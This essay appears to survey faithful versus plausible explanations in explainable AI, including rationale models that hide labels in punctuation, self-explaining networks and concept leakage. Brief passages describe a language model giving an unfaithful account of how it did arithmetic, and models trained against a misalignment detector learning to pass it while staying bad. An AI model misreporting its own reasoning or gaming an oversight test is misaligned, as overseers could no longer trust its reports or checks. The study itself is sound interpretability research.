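# Faithful by Construction versus Faithful by Inspection in Explainable Models

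## What a faithful explanation is and two ways of getting one

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that aims to give people reasons for what a model does, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan or why a language model answered as it did. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Researchers look for faithful explanations in two broad ways. Some design or train a model so that a particular explanation has to be true of it. Others don't change the training, and test explanations of the finished model.

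An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, correctly gives 95 as the answer to 36 + 59. When a user asks how it got the answer, its explanation is the standard school method of carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the network actually uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the total and another that computes its exact last digit. Claude's explanation is therefore convincing but false. The two-path account is closer to the truth, though Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

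Claude is not necessarily lying here. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without anything similar to imitate. If so, the explanation and the answer have different origins and would match only by luck.

### Why faithfulness is hard to see

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility in a form that much later work cites. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

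Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, illustrate that faithfulness and plausibility are independent. If we start with an explanation that is both faithful and plausible, then replace the model with one that decides differently but leave the explanation unchanged, readers will find it just as convincing even though it no longer describes how the model decides.

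So asking people what they think of an explanation cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg even argue that human judgement should play no part in the test, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them does not settle it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with the right answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

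They also doubt that anyone will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will depart from what the model does, and a determined critic can always find such an input. They would rather grade how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs.

### Weights, activations, losses and rewards

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, which stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results are its *activations*, which change with the input. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that people specify how models learn, not what they learn.

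Training usually works through a *loss*, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the right one. An algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over many examples. In reinforcement learning, where there may be no right answer to compare with, a scoring rule gives the model's behaviour a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods optimise only the number the developer specified, so they can produce weights that score well but that the developer would have hated.

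Researchers often use two tools to look inside a trained network. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues caution researchers about what they conclude from presence alone. An *intervention* tests use by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activations that stood for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced those activations with the ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model was relying on that intermediate step and had not simply memorised the answer.

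### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Methods that seek faithfulness through the architecture or the training objective aim for faithfulness *by construction*. Methods that produce and test explanations after training, on a model that nobody altered for the purpose, aim for faithfulness *by inspection*, or post hoc. This split is common in engineering. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out priorities for safety research, separates designing a system to meet its specification from verifying that it does, and classes interpretability as verification. Barez and colleagues list methods of both kinds.

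The best-known argument for faithfulness by construction is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The usual explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates it. This explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it were perfect, people could use it in place of the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

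Even a simple model that always agrees with the original can be an unfaithful explanation, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS might not depend on race. Age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so the simple model can use race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal record.

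Her alternative for this task fits in a sentence. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predict no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found those three rules by searching for the list that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the amount of accuracy the developer will give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, each extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida the list does about as well as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. There is no gap between explanation and model for anyone to worry about, because the explanation is the model.

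Rudin concedes that such models are harder to make and sell. They need experts in the subject, the search can be very hard computationally, and a company will struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. But she calls the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth. Her evidence for that is mostly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. For images, she says only that *some forms* of interpretability can be added without losing accuracy. Her argument is weakest for today's general-purpose models, because no list of rules translates a novel or writes a program.

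Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is also weaker than it seems, because it shows only that a short explanation cannot include everything a large model does. An incomplete explanation can still be accurate about the part it covers, and an intervention like the one on Texas tests the network itself rather than a model that imitates it. Jacovi and Goldberg start from nearly the same premise as Rudin but conclude that we need better ways to grade how faithful explanations are.

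The post-hoc camp's main reply is practical. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes companies as picking a general-purpose model off the shelf and thinking about explanation later. Most lack the staff to build their own interpretable model, even for decisions about loans and insurance. Most research also focuses on predictive performance, so the people who build interpretable models are always catching up. On this view, it makes more sense to work on methods that can explain whatever model comes next. Rudin's side answers that companies' current preferences are a poor guide to what is safe, and that a general method is worthless if it cannot produce faithful explanations.

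Madsen and colleagues think both camps took faithfulness for granted. Designers who aim for faithfulness by construction often constrain only part of the model. The standard example is attention, a component that computes a weighted sum and whose weights people read as the importance of each word. The sum is transparent, but in the classic models its inputs come from an opaque network that has already mixed the words together, so a large weight on the third position need not mean that the third word mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of this when they wrote that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify.

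The record of explanation by inspection is no better. Researchers have proposed many methods for scoring which words or pixels matter, but others have repeatedly shown that the scores are unfaithful, disagree with each other, or hold up only for certain models and tasks. Researchers also found that probes for grammatical properties, which had looked successful, could do equally well on untrained networks.

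Madsen and colleagues sketch three ways out, and each of them involves training:

- Optimise the model so that some chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. They note a trap that early versions fell into. When one network picks out the important words and a second predicts from them, the first can learn to signal the answer through its choice of words. The explanation then carries the prediction in code and explains nothing.
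- Design the model so that anyone can easily *measure* the faithfulness of an explanation, then search for the explanation that scores best.
- Have the model produce its own explanation along with its answer, as chatbots do. In 2024 they knew of no way to make these self-explanations faithful. Developers had trained models on explanations written by people, who have no view of the model's workings either, so the training rewarded sounding right.

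They do not claim to have shown that any of the three works. They expect each to come with a persuasive new argument for trusting its explanations, and with flaws that nobody has yet learned to spot.

### Four things training can do

The phrase "designed to be explained" covers several quite different procedures that fail in different ways. It helps to ask how training contributed to the explanation.

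One way to get a faithful explanation is to *restrict the architecture* so that the model can only make predictions in a certain way. Rudin's rule list is the extreme case. A milder one is a network that has to select a few words and predict from those alone. The structure's guarantees hold for every input, but they cover only the part of the model that the designer restricted.

It may have *added a measure of the explanation to the loss or the reward*. Nothing in the model's structure then forces the explanation to be true. Training adjusts the weights to improve the score, and someone has to check whether the explanation also became more faithful.

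Training may instead have *made a later test valid*. In one such test, a researcher deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. A network trained only on whole sentences may change its answer simply because a sentence with missing words is unlike its training data. Training on sentences with missing words removes or at least reduces that possibility. This training doesn't reward any explanation, so it falls somewhere between construction and inspection.

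Finally, training may have left out explanation, in which case all the evidence has to come from tests on the finished model. Such training didn't reward the model for looking good on those tests or for being easy to explain.

### Goodhart's law and the held-out measure

Putting a measure into training runs into Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind is the mildest. Height correlates imperfectly with skill at basketball, so a team that drafts on height alone will get tall players who are less good than their height suggested. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation leads to cases where the old correlation no longer holds, often with little warning. *On Goodhart's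 law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result can range from useless to actively harmful, depending on how the measure and the goal differ.

Schuff and colleagues found signs of Goodhart's law in explanations. They studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and point to the supporting sentences, and compared its official score with ratings from 75 people. The score and the ratings correlated moderately among earlier entries, but the correlation was weaker among later ones and in some cases negative. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only ten real systems and the ratings measure how good the explanations seemed to people, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness. Still, the correlation weakened even though developers had only competed on the score and had not included it in a training loss.

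The usual protection in machine learning is a *held-out measure*, a test that played no part in training the model. Researchers routinely keep back some data to see how the model handles new examples, but this can fail to reveal a problem. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from one training system and 1.2% from the other, so knowing only which system an image came from was enough to score 0.861. A separate network trained to identify the hospital system was right more than 99.9% of the time for those two, helped by the metal token that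 technicians place in the corner of the image. When the researchers evened out the pneumonia rates in the training data, the gap in scores between the old and new hospitals almost disappeared. The first held-out test did little to reveal the problem because its images contained the same shortcut as the training data.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses numbers to show why holding a test back from training should matter so much. The paper is about alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, but the same arithmetic applies to faithfulness. Suppose that 10 in 100 training recipes give a good model, and that a test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones. If a developer trains 100 models, tests them afterwards and throws away the failures, 9 good models and 9 bad ones will remain. A model that passes is therefore good with probability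 50%, up from 10%. Suppose instead that the developer adds the test to the loss, and that a tiny change of weights is enough to make a bad model pass while it stays bad. Training will probably find that change. Nearly every model will then pass, and the chance that a passing model is good will fall back to about 10%.

The post also gives a more everyday version. Someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker can find one easily by stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence. But if they first put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the first person to reach a translation app will win.

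A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that this considers only one effect of training on the test. The odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more often good models pass than bad ones. Training on the test shrinks the second factor, but it may raise the first. If it lifted the share of good models from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless, the developer would still be better off, because 60% of passing models would be good rather than 50%. That seems right, but the developer could not learn of the improvement from the test, since every model would now pass it. They would need another measure that the training had not affected and that does not fail in the same cases.

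Training a model on a measure of faithfulness raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the training makes the model's explanations more faithful. The second is whether a high score on the measure is still evidence of faithfulness after that training.

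## Rationale models and self-explaining networks

A *rationale* is the part of an input that a model offers as the reason for its prediction. If a model reads a beer review and predicts how the reviewer rated the beer's appearance, the rationale might be the phrase about its colour. Rationale models restrict the architecture so that the prediction has to come from the rationale alone. Most of them follow the design that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), which consists of two networks:

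1. A *selector* reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of staying in. A random draw from those probabilities decides which words stay.
2. A *predictor* receives only those words and predicts the rating.

Nobody tells the selector which words matter. The two networks train together on one loss:

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words kept + λ₂ × switches between kept and dropped words

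The second term favours short rationales, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. Training samples selections for each review and makes those with a low loss more likely.

People had marked which sentences in about 1,000 beer reviews discussed each aspect of the beer. Of the words the selector picked for appearance, 96.3% were in sentences marked as discussing it, compared with 80.6% for a model that picked words by attention weight. This score measures plausibility, or agreement with people, so the case for faithfulness rested on the architecture.

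*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "certification of exclusion" for the architecture's guarantee that a word outside the rationale cannot have contributed to the prediction. This holds for the predictor, but the selector reads the whole review, so a word it leaves out can still affect which words it picks.

### Training the two parts separately

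Joint training is also unreliable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) reran the 2016 design on a sentiment task in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, and its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending only on the random seed. They proposed a pipeline called FRESH, which trains the parts one after another. First, a classifier learns the task from full texts. A scoring method, such as attention, then ranks the words by how important they seem to that classifier, and the top 10 to 30% become the rationale. Finally, a new classifier learns the task from the rationales alone.

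The importance scores don't have to be faithful, because the explanation is only about the last classifier, whose only input is that explanation. The table gives the best variant of each method, scored by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
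| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training does better than joint training on four of the five tasks and nearly ties on the other. The rationales were less impressive when people had to use them. Crowd workers shown one unbroken passage from each of 100 film reviews guessed the sentiment correctly 92% of the time with FRESH's passages, 88% with the jointly trained model's and 84% with random passages of the same length. On reading comprehension, they were correct 69% of the time with FRESH's passages, 57% with the jointly trained model's and 65% with random ones, so FRESH barely beat random selection.

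Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show why it selected a particular rationale or how the predictor uses it. With separate training, the selector is not optimized to work with the predictor. But the selection can still depend on the answer, because the importance scores come from a model trained to predict that answer from the full text.

### A code made of punctuation

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) gives a clear example of this weakness. Suppose every review contains at least one full stop and one comma. The selector uses the whole review to work out whether it is positive, then picks a full stop if it is and a comma if it isn't. The predictor learns that a full stop means positive and a comma means negative.

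If the selector judges every review correctly, the predictor is always right. The rationale is faithful by the usual definition, because it is the predictor's only input. But when the model calls a review positive, the rationale is just ".", which doesn't tell a reader why.

The loss favours this arrangement. An honest rationale for a good-looking beer might be the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which add a penalty of 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. A single full stop in the middle of the review adds only λ₁ + 2λ₂. If both lead to the right prediction, the loss is 5λ₁ lower with the full stop, so the penalty meant to make rationales readable favours a meaningless one.

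If changing "delicious" to "disgusting" outside the rationale changes the selector's classification, the selector picks a comma and the prediction flips. The changed word then determines the prediction, even though the architecture marks it as irrelevant.

The selector can encode the label in the position of the word it selects, without using punctuation. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved a general version of this for jointly trained models that are penalized for each feature they keep, where a feature is a word or a pixel. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best-scoring solution keeps at most one feature per input, and the choice of feature identifies the class. With enough features, the choice can also convey how uncertain the selector is.

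### Evidence that trained models use codes

That proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may never reach. So Jethani and colleagues tested trained models, starting with L2X, an earlier select-then-predict method, on pictures of handwritten digits. L2X identified 96.0% of the digits using a single selected pixel from each picture.

To test whether the pixels contained that information, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on pictures with a random half of the pixels hidden. EVAL-X wasn't trained on the selector's choices, so it couldn't learn a code from them. Given the pixels L2X selected, it was right 11.4% of the time, about as good as guessing among ten digits. For two other jointly trained methods, accuracy fell from about 93% with their own predictors to 50.3% and 56.9% with EVAL-X. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, all three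 methods scored at least 73% with their own predictors and between 51.7% and 54.0% with EVAL-X, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A fresh predictor trained on the selected pixels would have learned the code too, so testing it on held-out data would not have revealed the problem.

Yu and colleagues instead trained an extra predictor on the words the selector left out. On reviews about a beer's appearance, a model with the full text scored 87.1%. One of their selectors first predicted the label and then picked words to go with it. Its rationales gave 87.0% accuracy, but the words it left out gave 85.8%, so almost all the evidence remained outside the rationales. The 2016 design left less evidence outside, with 81.4% accuracy from its rationales and 74.6% from the remaining words.

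In another run, the 2016 design mostly selected colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color", and ignored "thick lacing". Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had divided the colours into positive and negative sets. This is weaker evidence than the single pixel, since colour may be a real sign of whether a drinker liked how a beer looked. Yu and colleagues also expect codes to be less common when the target is a numerical rating, which gives the selector finer feedback than a yes-or-no label. That may be partly why the original beer results looked so clean.

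The problem persists in recent work. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its rationale network degenerated in most cases, eventually selecting the first sentence for one class and any later sentence for the other. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes poor rationales when the networks start from pretrained language models, so better components haven't solved the problem. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still counts selectors that encode the class as an open problem, along with interlocking, in which one network adapts too quickly to the other's early, nearly random output and both get stuck.

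Liu and colleagues give a real example, which they call cherry-picked, of the 2016 design selecting only the full stop from a positive beer review. They also had a selector pick a random 10% of each review and trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that a predictor can learn to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label, which then trains the selector to pick more of them. The 95% accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, so some of it is probably due to memorisation.

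### Ways to break the code

Yu and colleagues add a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and they train the selector to make it fail. This penalizes a selector that picks only a full stop, because the third network can still predict the label from "delicious". With the third network added, the selector that predicts the label first kept an accuracy of 85.3%, and accuracy from the unselected words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%. This training forces the selector to include the evidence, but the predictor could still ignore it and go by the position of the words.

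In REAL-X, the remedy from Jethani and colleagues, the predictor learns only from random selections, so it and the selector cannot develop a shared code. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, far above the other methods. It also fixed a second fault, which involves features that matter only because they determine which other features to look at. In a patient with chest pain, for instance, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death. A jointly trained selector can use such a feature to make its selection without including the feature itself. In artificial data with a feature of this kind, REAL-X selected it every time, while the other methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

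EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor, so REAL-X is trained for nearly the same objective that the test measures. Two radiologists provided a more independent check by ranking four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. But the radiologists judged whether a selection would support a diagnosis, so their rankings again measure plausibility.

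Liu and colleagues train an attacker to search each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can find one in a negative review. They then train the predictor to treat the words the attacker selects as uninformative. Genuine praise should be harder to find in a negative review, so the predictor should still treat it as a sign of a positive one. The method outperformed other recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

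*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* took a more basic approach, saving the network at several points in training and keeping only versions whose rationales fell in roughly the same places for both classes. So a model meant to be faithful by construction needed inspection before use, and this inspection catches only codes that signal the class through the rationale's position.

### What readers take a rationale to mean

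Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that the problem starts with what readers assume about highlighted words. Readers will probably take them either as a summary, which the model made before reaching a decision and which contains everything the decision used, or as evidence, which the model picked out afterwards to support its decision. Select-then-predict models don't guarantee that either reading is correct. The selector may already have made the decision, in which case the real order is predict, select, predict, and the user sees only the last two steps.

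They tested for codes by training a classifier that saw only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it guessed the decision of the jointly trained 2016 model 69.1% of the time and that of the separately trained FRESH 54.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. On news topics, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4% respectively, where chance is 25%. This shows that separate training still leaves some information about the answer in the pattern of selection. As they say, it doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, because useful words may tend to come at different places in different kinds of text.

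In their most worrying case, the rationale doesn't show the reason for the verdict, even though the selector uses no code. The example is an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, which avoid such words. The selector then reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. If the film were about Hawaii, the verdict would be positive. Unlike a full stop, "disappointed" looks like a plausible rationale, so a reader would think the model had misread a mild complaint and would have no reason to suspect that the country had affected the verdict.

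Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order to predict, select, verify. The predictor decides from the full text, the selector then picks some words, and the predictor has to reach the same decision from those words alone. The selector can't sway a decision that the predictor has already made, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But the guarantee is much weaker, because words that are enough to reproduce the decision may not have produced it. Many selections may pass, so the method needs another rule for choosing a useful one.

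### Self-explaining neural networks

Rationale models leave the predictor itself opaque. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to open it up, starting from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. They let the coefficients change with the input and replaced raw features with a small number of concepts:

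f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is how much that concept counts for that input. The explanation is the list of these pairs. Neural networks compute the coefficients θᵢ(x), and they also compute the concepts if nobody supplies them.

The formula on its own guarantees very little. Any opaque function F can be written this way, with one concept that always equals 1 and a coefficient of F(x). The sum is then exactly right but explains nothing. Jethani and colleagues similarly argue that when a network learns to output the coefficients of a linear explanation, the coefficients can encode the label, just as a choice of pixels can.

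For this reason, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty to the loss:

λ × ‖∇f(x) − Σᵢ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x)‖

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the input. The first term is how the output responds to a small change in x, and the second is how it would respond if the coefficients stayed fixed. When the two agree, the model behaves like a linear model near x, and people can read its coefficients as they would a linear model's.

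Suppose there is one concept, h(x) = x, and the network has learned the coefficient θ(x) = x, so that f(x) = x². At x = 2 the coefficient is 2, so a reader would expect an increase of 0.1 in x to add 0.2 to the output. The output instead rises by 0.41, from 4 to 4.41, because the slope at x = 2 is 4. The penalty before multiplying by λ is |4 − 2| = 2, which pushes training towards a function whose coefficients are close to its local slope with respect to each concept.

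The method therefore guarantees that the terms add up to the output on every input, because the architecture computes the output as their sum. Training only encourages the coefficients to be stable, and that stability may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, the network scored 99.11% without it and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. The network's coefficients were also much more stable under small changes of input than the scores from post-hoc methods, but the penalty had trained the network for something close to that test, and the post-hoc methods had no such training. The test of faithfulness has a similar problem. It switches off a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, then compares the drop in the model's confidence with the original coefficient. Much of the agreement is built in, because the model computes its output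 from a sum of the concepts weighted by those same coefficients.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, pointed out that the penalty stabilises the coefficients but does not protect the concepts. They slightly altered a picture of a 9 so that its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still answered 9 and, to their surprise, its coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, the concept values of altered pictures were often closer to those of some picture of a different digit than the concept values of unaltered pictures of the same digit were to each other.

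The attack also suggests that the network makes its decision when it computes the coefficients. If two pictures have nearly the same concept values but get different answers, the difference must come from the coefficients. An opaque network computes these from the whole picture, much as the selector in a rationale model can determine the answer before the predictor receives any text.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies a picture by its distance from learned examples, called prototypes. Its coefficients are constants, so it gets a perfect score on the stability measure. They were still able to alter a picture of a 2 so that its nearest prototype was a 0 while the network still classified it as a 2. They suggest also training the concepts to resist such changes. That would make the concept values steadier, but the values could still carry information beyond what their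 labels describe, a problem known as leakage in models whose concepts have human names.

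## Concept bottleneck models and the information that leaks through them

In a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose the concepts and label them in the training data. One network, g, turns an input into a score for each concept, such as the probability that a bird's wing is black. A second network, f, predicts the final label from those scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the idea its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Developers have since put concept layers into large language models such as Steerling-8B.

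Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from people's concept labels, and the label loss measures how far the final prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concepts. The classifier f never sees g's imperfect scores until someone uses the model.
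- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- *Joint* training fits both networks at once to label loss + λ × concept loss. A larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right, and with λ at zero the model is an ordinary network.

The architecture guarantees that f receives nothing except the scores. As with rationale models, it doesn't restrict what the earlier network puts into them.

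### Birds, knees and corrections by hand

Koh and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. An ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the birds, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the independently trained one 24.0%. A second task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, for which the bottleneck used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Its typical error was 0.418, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441.

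The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept. If the model misses a bone spur, a radiologist can change the bone spur score and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones, and two corrections per X-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections worked poorly when joint training had put little weight on the concepts, as Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) note in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*.

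Corrections are less informative on the bird dataset. Koh and colleagues used majority voting to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, and each species has its own pattern of labels. Correcting all 112 concepts therefore amounts to giving f the species.

### How a concept score can reveal the species

Suppose a model scores "wing is black" at 0.91 for every crow and 0.93 for every blackbird. A reader would correctly take both scores as a confident yes, but f can learn that 0.91 means crow and 0.93 means blackbird.

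This extra information is called *leakage*. Joint training encourages it because it lowers the label loss while barely changing the concept loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, when a concept is present, a score of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.094 and a score of 0.93 gives a loss of 0.073. The selector and predictor in a rationale model can develop the same kind of private code, but here the code is in the second decimal place of the concept scores.

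Two papers from 2021 gave the first demonstrations. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected each concept score, and found that the scores for concepts such as leg colour depended on the whole bird. This shows where a score comes from, but not how f uses it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that fractional scores can carry information about the label or other concepts, and that f can exploit it.

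Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every label right. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true concept values, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points.

### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, in bits. The mutual information I(a; b) is how much of the uncertainty about b disappears when we learn a. If cᵢ is the true value of concept i and ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, then

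concept-task leakage (CTL) = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

inter-concept leakage (ICL) = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

CTL is the extra information that a score carries about the label, and ICL is the extra information that it carries about another concept. A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts. Here is an invented case with four equally common species:

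| Species | Black wing? | Score | Thick beak? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Yes | 0.91 | Yes | 0.90 |
| Blackbird | Yes | 0.93 | No | 0.10 |
| Cardinal | No | 0.05 | Yes | 0.90 |
| Bluebird | No | 0.05 | No | 0.10 |

Identifying one of four species takes 2 bits. Knowing whether the wing is black leaves two candidates, so it gives 1 bit. The wing *score* identifies the species for half the birds (2 bits) and leaves two candidates for the other half (1 bit), so it gives 1.5 bits on average. The score's CTL is therefore 1.5/2 − 1/2 = 0.25.

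In this example, a bird's actual wing colour is independent of its beak. But a wing score of 0.91 or 0.93 reveals which beak the bird has. Half the birds have one of these scores, so the wing and beak scores share 0.5 bits of information. The wing score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the beak score has an entropy of 1 bit, which gives an ICL of 0.5/√(1.5 × 1), or about 0.41. Rounding the scores to yes or no would bring both measures to zero.

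Real scores vary from bird to bird, so researchers have to estimate these quantities. Across eight test settings, Parisini and colleagues compared CTL with the accuracy that models lost when someone corrected every concept. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older leakage measure.

### When corrections make the model worse

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that uses invented robots of two types, so the researchers know exactly which body parts determine the type. When a bottleneck model used the right concepts, perfectly correcting its concept predictions raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. When an image-and-text model had supplied the concept labels for training, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

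To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's own scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's yes-or-no answers, so a model that used only those answers should have made the same predictions. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have been relying on the fractions that rounding removed.

### Where the bird accuracy comes from

The bird dataset also has labels that describe each photograph separately. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on these labels alone, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. Published bottleneck models score above 70%. A model using only the listed concepts could exceed 37.5%, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and an image contains finer evidence than a yes or no. But the listed concepts seem unlikely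 to account for the gap between 37.5% and 70%.

Majority voting explains some of the leakage. If most crows in the dataset have visible black legs, every crow gets the label "black legs", including one whose legs are hidden. The voted labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A concept detector that scores well above that must be recognising the species and predicting its usual features.

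Saralajew and colleagues then restricted each detector to small patches of the image. The accuracy with which a separate classifier could identify the species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even these restricted detectors used the bird's head as a stand-in for its body, wing and tail. A score can therefore mislead someone who corrects it after looking at the wing, either because the detector relied on another part of the bird or because the score's exact value carries extra information about the species.

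### Attempts to narrow the bottleneck

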